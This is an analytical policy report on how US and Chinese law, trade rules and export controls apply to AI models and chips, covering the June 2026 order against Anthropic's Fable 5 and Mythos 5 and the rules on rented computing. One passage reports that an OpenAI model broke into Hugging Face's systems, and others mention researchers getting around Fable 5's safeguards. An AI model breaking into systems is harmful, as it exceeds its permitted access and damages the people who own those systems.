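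The Biden administration had suggested a way to compensate WTO members hurt by another member's security measure. According to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), the injured member could bring a "non-violation" claim. It would have to show that the measure took away benefits it was entitled to expect, but not that the measure broke a rule. The two sides could then rebalance their concessions, and the country that imposed the measure could keep it. This seems a sensible compromise for AI rules, because a panel could estimate lost sales without seeing secret evidence about a model. But for model weights released for free, there may be no lost sales to estimate, and the March proposal on security leaves it unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the idea.

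### China's complaint about chips

China has already brought one WTO dispute over AI technology. On 12 December 2022, it requested consultations with the United States over controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the US trade representative's office. Consultations are private talks that must take place before a dispute can go to a panel. According to the Taipei Times (2023), China was challenging the 2018 export control law and the regulations under it.

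The United States agreed to talks with China and let Taiwan join because Taiwan had 26 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. But in her letter accepting Taiwan's request, the American ambassador repeated that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve national security issues (Pagán, 2023). The complaint appears to have gone no further, since there is no public sign that China asked for a panel.

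China may have decided that a WTO ruling was not worth having if the United States could block it by appealing to an Appellate Body with no members. It may also have worried that a win would strictly limit the security exception, including for its own export controls. When the ministry attacked the DeepSeek ban in October 2026, it promised "all necessary measures" but asked Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review. Its reported statement did not mention the WTO.

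### The protection for "informational materials"

American courts can block a rule immediately, and a statute may give them grounds to do so without deciding a constitutional question. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and strengthened in 1994, bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". It covers these materials in any format, and its examples include publications, films, records and CD-ROMs.

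The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers rest on the 1977 act, so the amendment limits both those powers and Treasury sanctions. In 2020 the Trump administration used the act's emergency powers to restrict the video app TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the restrictions would probably have stopped the flow of informational materials. President Biden withdrew the underlying order before an appeals court ruled.

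Whether a model's weights count as "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment is unsettled. The argument for including them is that weights are a published file that people copy like any other, and Congress deliberately left the list of materials open. The argument against is that the listed items all carry something for a person to read, watch or hear, while weights are useful only because a computer can run them. The first argument seems slightly better because the list includes CD-ROMs, which often contained software, but a court worried about hacking could easily decide the other way.

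The government does not seem to dispute that the amendment binds it. In a brief in a case about sanctions on a foreign prosecutor, the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, quotes the government as accepting that an order under the 1977 act cannot prohibit sending such materials. Any dispute is therefore likely to be about which materials qualify. The Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only material that already exists, a condition that published weights meet more clearly than a hosted model's answers do. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 nevertheless argue that a model's answers qualify too, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

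If the amendment covers model weights, sanctions on Alibaba could not stop Airbnb from downloading a free copy of Qwen. They could probably still stop Airbnb from paying Alibaba to train a new version. An executive order on host liability would also be vulnerable if it relied on the 1977 act, because requiring a guarantee that no host can give would indirectly restrict the model. The amendment does not limit purchasing bans or the separate law on export controls. Congress can also avoid it by passing a new law, as it did against TikTok in 2024.

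### Whether published weights are speech

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, binds Congress as well as the president. Moonshot could not use the amendment to defend what it publishes from Beijing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American user or host would have to sue instead, claiming its own right to receive or distribute the model. The best precedent for such a suit is from 1965, when the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda.

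Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on this right to receive ideas from any source. He adds that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. An article in Lawfare argues that language models deserve especially strong protection because they are models of "pure speech". If courts agreed, a ban would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use the least restrictive way of acting on it.

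*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) makes the best opposing argument. Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, which is why some courts have protected it. But weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar point about what models produce. A chatbot can offer an opinion that its user and everyone at the company reject, so its answer is hard to treat as a message from one human to another. The article still accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

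Model weights might count as speech even though people can't read them. People can't read the groove of a record either, and a ban on records would restrict speech. But a record plays back what somebody composed, whereas a model writes text that nobody composed and can also break into a computer. The best guide is probably a 2001 case in which a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but let the government regulate what the program did. Under that approach, restrictions on weights would face intermediate scrutiny, which means the government would need an important reason unrelated to the ideas expressed and could not restrict much more speech than necessary.

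*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave the government little room to regulate open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. In older film censorship cases, those protections meant short deadlines and a prompt court decision. A system like China's, in which officials check a model's politics before the public may use it, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

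### What the TikTok ruling covers

A 2024 federal law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted the government's concern that China could collect sensitive data on 170 million American users, and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

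The same reasoning would support a law against DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China. The 2024 law itself probably doesn't cover a chatbot, because Congress wrote it for apps where users see one another's posts. The ruling gives the government much less support for banning downloaded weights. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba receives no data, so the government would need a different reason for a ban.

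A political reason for banning Chinese models would be the riskiest legally. A law that banned them for repeating Communist Party narratives would target ideas and probably face strict scrutiny. Backdoors and hacking are better reasons, but the government would need evidence that a ban addressed them and would have to consider lawful uses. The Atlantic Council cites a survey of start-up founders in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. It also describes how Hugging Face, after an OpenAI model had broken into its systems, investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models blocked the work. A complete ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using that model.

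A 1959 Supreme Court decision bears on host liability. The Court struck down a city law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because sellers would then stock only what they had read. If model weights are speech, a host that must guarantee a model it cannot fully inspect is in much the same position. The government could reply that it was punishing security failures, not ideas. A rule that made hosts liable only for known flaws, or for skipping a reasonable test, would be much easier to defend.

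Purchasing bans are the safest in American courts too. The Atlantic Council, which opposes a general ban, accepts that the government has wide freedom to decide not to buy a model. In 2018 an appeals court rejected Kaspersky's argument that Congress had unlawfully punished the company by name when it banned Kaspersky software from federal systems, and DeepSeek would probably lose the same argument. But the government may not use its purchasing power to punish a supplier for its views, as the judge found in Anthropic's case. It also generally may not use a contract to control what a company says outside the contract. If weights are protected as speech, a rule that barred contractors from using Chinese models even for private customers could be challenged on that ground.

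## Export controls on access to AI models

The US government can also decide which foreigners may use American models. In June 2026 it issued an order that treated access to two Anthropic models as an export, although customers never received a copy of the models. The order lasted 18 days and ended before any court could decide whether it was lawful, so officials could try the same approach with another model. American developers had already turned away most Chinese customers under their own rules. That summer, the Chinese government considered limits on foreigners' use of Chinese models.

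### The control list, deemed exports and private letters

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under a 2018 law, cover software and "technology" as well as goods. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design of an advanced chip. Most controls appear on a public list that describes each item by its technical features. An exporter can look up its product, see whether a sale to a particular country needs a licence, and apply for one.

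A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons. An American chipmaker that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas who isn't a permanent resident, for example, is exporting the design to India.

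BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and public restrictions often follow. The letters are useful when a shipment is about to leave, but because they are private, other companies can't read the rule or prepare for it, and one developer may face a restriction that its competitors don't.

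In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most capable closed models to the control list as part of the wider AI diffusion rule. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted published weights. In May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement, so the entry may formally still exist. Either way, BIS was not enforcing any listed control on AI models in June 2026. The rule's model controls covered only weights, so they would not have stopped foreigners from using a hosted model.

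### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration considered the flaw serious, while Anthropic considered it minor.

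The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Earlier official advice helps explain why Anthropic had no such check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had told a cloud computing company that it didn't need to ask about its customers' nationality, because selling computing power was not an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that business customers might have to control every internal tool and automated agent that sent requests to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee could use it.

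The shutdown also cut off institutions that work closely with the US government. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models alongside CAISI, lost access while evaluating both models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could use the models, because it could name every organisation with access to Mythos 5 but not the members of the public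 who used Fable 5.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help the testers, supply computing power for government research, and report serious misuse quickly. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic had already said that the government should be able to block dangerous models through a fair legal process.

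The export controls seem to have worked partly as a bargaining tool. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made testing before release voluntary, and the letter imposing the controls ten days later gave Anthropic a strong reason to volunteer. Some restrictions also remained after the controls ended. A week later, Mythos 5 was still available only to some trusted American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to add others, including foreign partners.

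### Was a hosted model controlled technology?

The order was lawful only if the models counted as technology under the export rules, letting a foreigner use them counted as an export, and the powers Lutnick cited applied to every foreigner. Whether each of these conditions was met is open to dispute.

Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the export rules best because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights would affect foreign employees who handle them, possibly including researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

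The letter covered the models as a whole. Mayer Brown notes that technology must be information required for the development, production or use of some other item, and that the letter didn't identify such an item. The government could have named the equipment and software for cyberattacks that the export rules cover, because a model that writes attack code might supply information needed to develop them. This argument works better for individual answers than for a whole model, because instructions for building an attack tool might count as technology but help with a wedding speech would not.

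Anthropic could have replied that Fable 5 was exempt because the rules don't cover published software. The Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible because so many people had access to the model. It seems fairly weak, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines software as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Fable 5's users could read its answers, but they couldn't pass the model on.

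The exemption fits open-weight models much better, so a model that anyone can download is largely outside the rules. The government can most easily restrict models whose developers already control access to them. The House members who questioned Lutnick about the order asked in their letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability as Fable 5. If they did, the order would have kept foreigners from using Fable 5 but not from getting the capability that worried officials.

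### Is using a model a "release" of technology?

The best evidence against the order is advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself. In 2009 BIS told the cloud company that a provider of computing power does not ship software or technology to the customer. Five years later another company asked about an online store whose customers used programs on its servers without downloading them. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (BIS, 2014) concluded that this involved no export of software. Mayer Brown says companies across the industry have relied on these two opinions and a third from 2011, all of which are still on the BIS website.

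BIS's explanation of its 2016 definitions also favours Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review notes that, under this explanation, letting a foreigner see an item briefly doesn't necessarily release technology, and potential access alone isn't a release. The item has to reveal the technology behind it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees an answer, but not the model's weights, design or source code.

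The government could reply that a model's answers reveal enough for distillation. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of reconstruction is not enough. If the same reasoning applies to models, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer a release.

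This comparison is persuasive for foreigners in the United States but less so for those abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies to deemed exports, which happen inside the country. A company that sends controlled object code abroad may still need a licence. Judging by American complaints about Chinese developers, distillation may also recover more of a model's value than reverse engineering usually recovers from a program.

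In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't go that far. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access covers advanced chips in data centres, so it doesn't settle whether BIS can control remote access to models.

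The practical case for the order is stronger than the legal one. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed after the 2014 opinion that a foreigner uses a program on an American server in the same way as one installed at home. Where the program runs therefore matters little if officials are worried about what the user can do.

The old opinions also leave the government some room to control access to AI models. The 2014 opinion says there "may be export of technology" when customers use software in the cloud, even though there is no export of software. The 2009 opinion says a provider may be exporting technology if it sends customers unpublished manuals or technical advice on using its service. In both cases the customers got back their own data after processing, whereas an AI model can give users information they did not have, such as how to exploit a flaw in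 a particular program. An American engineer might need a licence to email the same instructions to a foreign intelligence service, and it is hard to see why the rule should differ when a model wrote them.

This is probably the government's best argument, but it doesn't justify the order Lutnick issued. Most answers contain no controlled information, and the letter required a licence before the model had written any of them. Rozenshtein says the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they did. A licence requirement for specified kinds of technical help would have been much easier to defend than one for all use of the model.

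### Could the order cover every foreigner?

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets BIS send an "is informed" letter about specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get the item. The other, from the 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The rule on military intelligence applies to a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered everyone from Canadians to Japanese. The government could argue that Anthropic couldn't detect a Chinese officer posing as a Canadian customer. That would be a good reason to require identity checks, but it doesn't explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knows. Mayer Brown accepts that public information supports the finding of a risk, but says a worldwide licence requirement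 on these grounds has no precedent.

The power over emerging technologies has no such list of countries, so it fits a worldwide order better. But the House members asked whether the Commerce Department had first given public notice and consulted other agencies, as the 2018 law requires. The department could answer that interim controls exist to allow quick action, but it would still need to explain when the normal process would begin.

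The department could have issued a milder order that required a licence only for users in the listed countries and made Anthropic verify the identity of anyone who asked for help with hacking. Some foreign agents would still have gained access by using false identities or American accomplices, but accomplices could also have got around the June order. The June order therefore seems stricter than necessary.

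### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company based in San Jose, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. It sells drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The company said the loss of Fable 5 threatened its existence. Anthropic did not join the case.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law. Legion had little choice but to argue this way, because that law exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. To win, a company usually has to show that the agency lacked the power to make the decision or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

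Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on whether use of a hosted model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. She is right that the government gave up nothing by lifting the order. A short control is hard to challenge because it can remove a product for weeks and end before a court hears the arguments.

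### Sanctions law and cloud services

The Treasury can use sanctions to forbid Americans to provide services, so it does not have to settle what counts as a release. When BIS advised the cloud company in 2009 that it needed no export licence, it also warned that the company might need the Treasury's permission to serve some countries and people. Since September 2024, sanctions on Russia have required American companies to get permission before supplying customers there with cloud services for software used to manage businesses or to design and manufacture products. The Treasury could write a similar rule for AI models.

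A sanctions rule on access to AI models would need a declared emergency and a defined target, usually a country, an organisation or a person. The United States has no general sanctions on China, so most Chinese companies are not covered. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, and the Commerce Department can't simply adopt the Treasury's treatment of cloud services, because the two departments' powers come from different laws. The Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials might also limit sanctions on a model's answers.

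If the June order was meant to keep Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence, sanctions on the organisations concerned would have been legally safer and would not have affected Canadian programmers or British testers. But Anthropic would still have had to identify users with false names or other people's accounts, which sanctions do not make easier.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

The US government sought a similar restriction on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, without publishing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on 25 June 2026 that two White House offices had asked the company to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began offering the model to about 20 companies the next day.

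OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models. In its own tests, the strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026). CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the government's decision as a "green light", but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was probably right about the law, because the executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. In practice, though, OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, and OpenAI let the government approve its first customers, which looks very much like a licence.

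The restriction on GPT-5.6 shut out unapproved users in the United States as well as abroad, so it was not an export control. Foreign buyers would still have had reason to worry, because the government had delayed or withdrawn the newest models of both leading American developers within a month.

Some evidence suggests that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. They treated OpenAI more gently, perhaps because it agreed to their request. The administration says Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before the letter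 arrived. The public evidence fits a real security concern made worse by a bad relationship, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

Ordinary protectionism does not explain either restriction well. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares and was valued at $965 billion in a recent funding round. The order took away the company's newest products and gave its foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. OpenAI might have gained some of those customers, but then it had to delay its own model.

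### The companies' own limits

The leading American developers restricted Chinese users before the US government did. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but Chinese developers could often reach its models through the API. In June 2024 the company told them it would block API traffic from unsupported countries, including China, starting on 9 July. Microsoft said its business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

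After OpenAI blocked access to its models from China, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free use of their own models or help in switching to them. The block therefore gave Chinese model developers some of the protection of an import ban, without any action by Beijing.

A block based on location misses Chinese companies that open accounts through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations from using Claude, wherever they operate, if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it doesn't serve, such as China. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

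Anthropic gave security reasons for the rule, including that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the state. It also said that Chinese-owned companies could use its models to improve their own and compete with American firms, so the rule has an openly commercial purpose too. Anthropic lost revenue because of the rule, which suggests that it took these concerns seriously, though giving up some sales now may be a good investment if it slows a competitor.

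Anthropic's rule is based on where customers are and who owns them, while the June order was based on nationality, so the same person could pass one test and fail the other.

| User | Anthropic's 2025 rule | June 2026 order as written |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen at a bank in London | Allowed | Barred without a licence |
| Canadian developer working for an American company | Allowed | Barred without a licence |
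| Chinese student in Boston on a visa | Allowed | Barred without a licence |
| American employee of a Californian company with a Chinese majority owner | Barred | Probably allowed |

The company's rule is better targeted if the aim is to deny a model to organisations under Beijing's influence. The order barred three users in the table with no known connection to the Chinese state, apart from one student's citizenship, and probably missed the company with a Chinese owner. But an ownership rule works only when customers tell the truth about who they are, and it misses those who gain access through proxies and resellers.

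Developers therefore also look for suspicious use. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 launched with safeguards that redirected some distillation-related requests to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. If the 90 to 99 percent reduction Anthropic reported for its October 2026 defences holds up against determined opponents, such safeguards may do more to stop distillation than the account rules, because they also work on customers whose real identity Anthropic doesn't know. But distillers will adapt, so a reduction measured against today's methods may not last.

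These safeguards can also affect honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 comes from a distillation campaign, and that a filter catches 95 percent of those requests but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop 950 of the 1,000 from distillers and interfere with about 50,000 from everyone else. Any filter for rare misuse has this problem unless it makes very few mistakes. Anthropic says the safeguard against hacking that it added to Fable 5 in June flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this has "real costs" for its relations with customers.

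### China's talks on its own models

While the US government was restricting Fable 5, Chinese officials were discussing similar limits on China's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes meetings over the previous month between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Three unnamed people said the talks covered the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said both closed and more open models were under discussion, and that the limits might apply only to future models.

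Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Beijing had already ordered Meta in April to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and in June it had tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

Two of the people said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. That is a good reason to improve China's defences but a weaker reason to keep Chinese models from foreigners, because limiting exports would not make Mythos less dangerous to China. Export limits might stop foreigners from finding weaknesses in the models that Chinese companies use, or from using China's best models in attacks. They might also help Beijing in negotiations, since many foreign businesses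 now rely on cheap Chinese models.

Chinese legal experts had already proposed limits at a roundtable in May, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones a security review. Developers would be barred from publishing the most sensitive models or allowed to offer them only within China.

The commerce ministry's draft of October 2026, which would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, is much milder than that proposal. It would also exempt hosted use, which is close to the position that BIS took in its cloud opinions and that Lutnick abandoned in his letter. Under the draft, a Chinese developer could serve its best model to a Canadian programmer without an export licence, whereas Anthropic needed one in June to do the same with Fable 5.

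The ministry may have chosen a mild draft because China gains customers and influence when foreigners use its models. Beijing also has less need for a formal rule on hosted models because it can pressure Chinese developers privately, much as the White House did with OpenAI. Officials quickly cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax for overseas use, which suggests that they have not so far used the new registration requirement to block exports.

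## What export controls on chips and computing have done

The United States has restricted chip sales to China for much longer than it has restricted access to models, so there is more evidence about the effects of the chip controls. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and the controls are a large part of the reason. It is harder to tell how much this has held back Chinese models.

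### The rules on chips

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it intended to refuse most applications. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 and R1 models. A further rule from BIS (2023) restricted those chips too, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation. In December 2024 BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly enough to avoid delays in processing. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the government never enforced it. Later that year the Trump administration required licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory.

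In January 2026 the administration loosened the rules for some chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they will be denied. One condition is that the chip was already on sale in the United States. In May, BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that a company headquartered in China still needs a licence for advanced chips it receives outside China.

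Beijing then discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200. This helps Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, much as an import barrier would, adding to the protection it already gets from the American controls. It also makes the controls harder to evaluate, because since January part of China's chip shortage has resulted from Beijing's own policy.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

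Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could legally rent them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to old BIS opinions that selling computing power is not an export. The new rule leaves much of that position in place. But it requires a licence to export or transfer the chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to serve certain foreign companies. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, the change of use can also require a licence.

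The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply these companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

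DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The limit is therefore a little over a third of what DeepSeek used, and far too low for training a leading model today. Spreading training over several sites doesn't help, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. But a company can answer customers' questions from many small, separate sites, since each answer is independent of the others. This may be why the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), expects Chinese labs to train models at home and run them abroad.

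The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, which should worry operators who relied on BIS's previous advice.

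A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high there. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives some support for this view, describing Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting some to China.

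BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still lets data centres run commercial recommender systems for Chinese companies, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, because BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. This fits a security motive, though an inspector will have to check that nobody trains a language model on the same chips. BIS also lets American-owned companies in the five countries receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian competitor. BIS can punish an American company more easily if the chips disappear, which is a reasonable ground for treating it differently. But local companies that accepted the same reporting and inspections would probably pose a similar risk, so the licence exemption looks partly protectionist.

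The rule also formally cancels the diffusion rule, including its entry for the weights of closed models, which was not being enforced. The United States now has no listed control on model weights, but its controls on computing power are stricter than before.

### How much computing power China has

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It puts the site's AI computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI equipment, and Epoch expects it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

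This compares two buildings, so it doesn't mean China has 7 percent of America's computing power. China could have many medium-sized sites, and a company can train a model across several of them, although that is harder. Epoch's estimate of chip production is a better guide to the whole country. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply each chip's performance by the number produced and find that Huawei makes roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve considerably by 2030 but not to catch up, because the export controls restrict its most important ways of increasing output.

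Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use restricted Nvidia chips and rent computing abroad. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, over five times the power capacity of Horinger. If they were all H100s, which use about 1.3 kilowatts each including their share of the server, there would be more than a million. Renting abroad appears to be about as important. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. The forecast it gives, 2.8 million by the end of 2027, was made in October, before the new rule.

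These estimates are rough and may overlap, but they suggest that a lot of computing power got past the controls and that China would have had even more without them, since companies don't normally smuggle or rent abroad what they can easily buy at home. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. If much of that was for Chinese customers, their demand for American chips was still strong.

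China's own chips are improving as a substitute for imported chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This commercial use is better evidence than a product launch, but it involves only running a finished model. Training is much harder to move to new chips because thousands of them have to work together for weeks, and a company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then run it on Huawei's.

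### The study of China's open AI ecosystem

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how Chinese developers responded to the controls. It combines Chinese policy documents, a database of open-weight releases, activity on the programming site GitHub, scientific preprints, their authors' company affiliations, and US patents. Its main finding is that Chinese developers turned towards open models more strongly than American developers did around the time of major US policy announcements.

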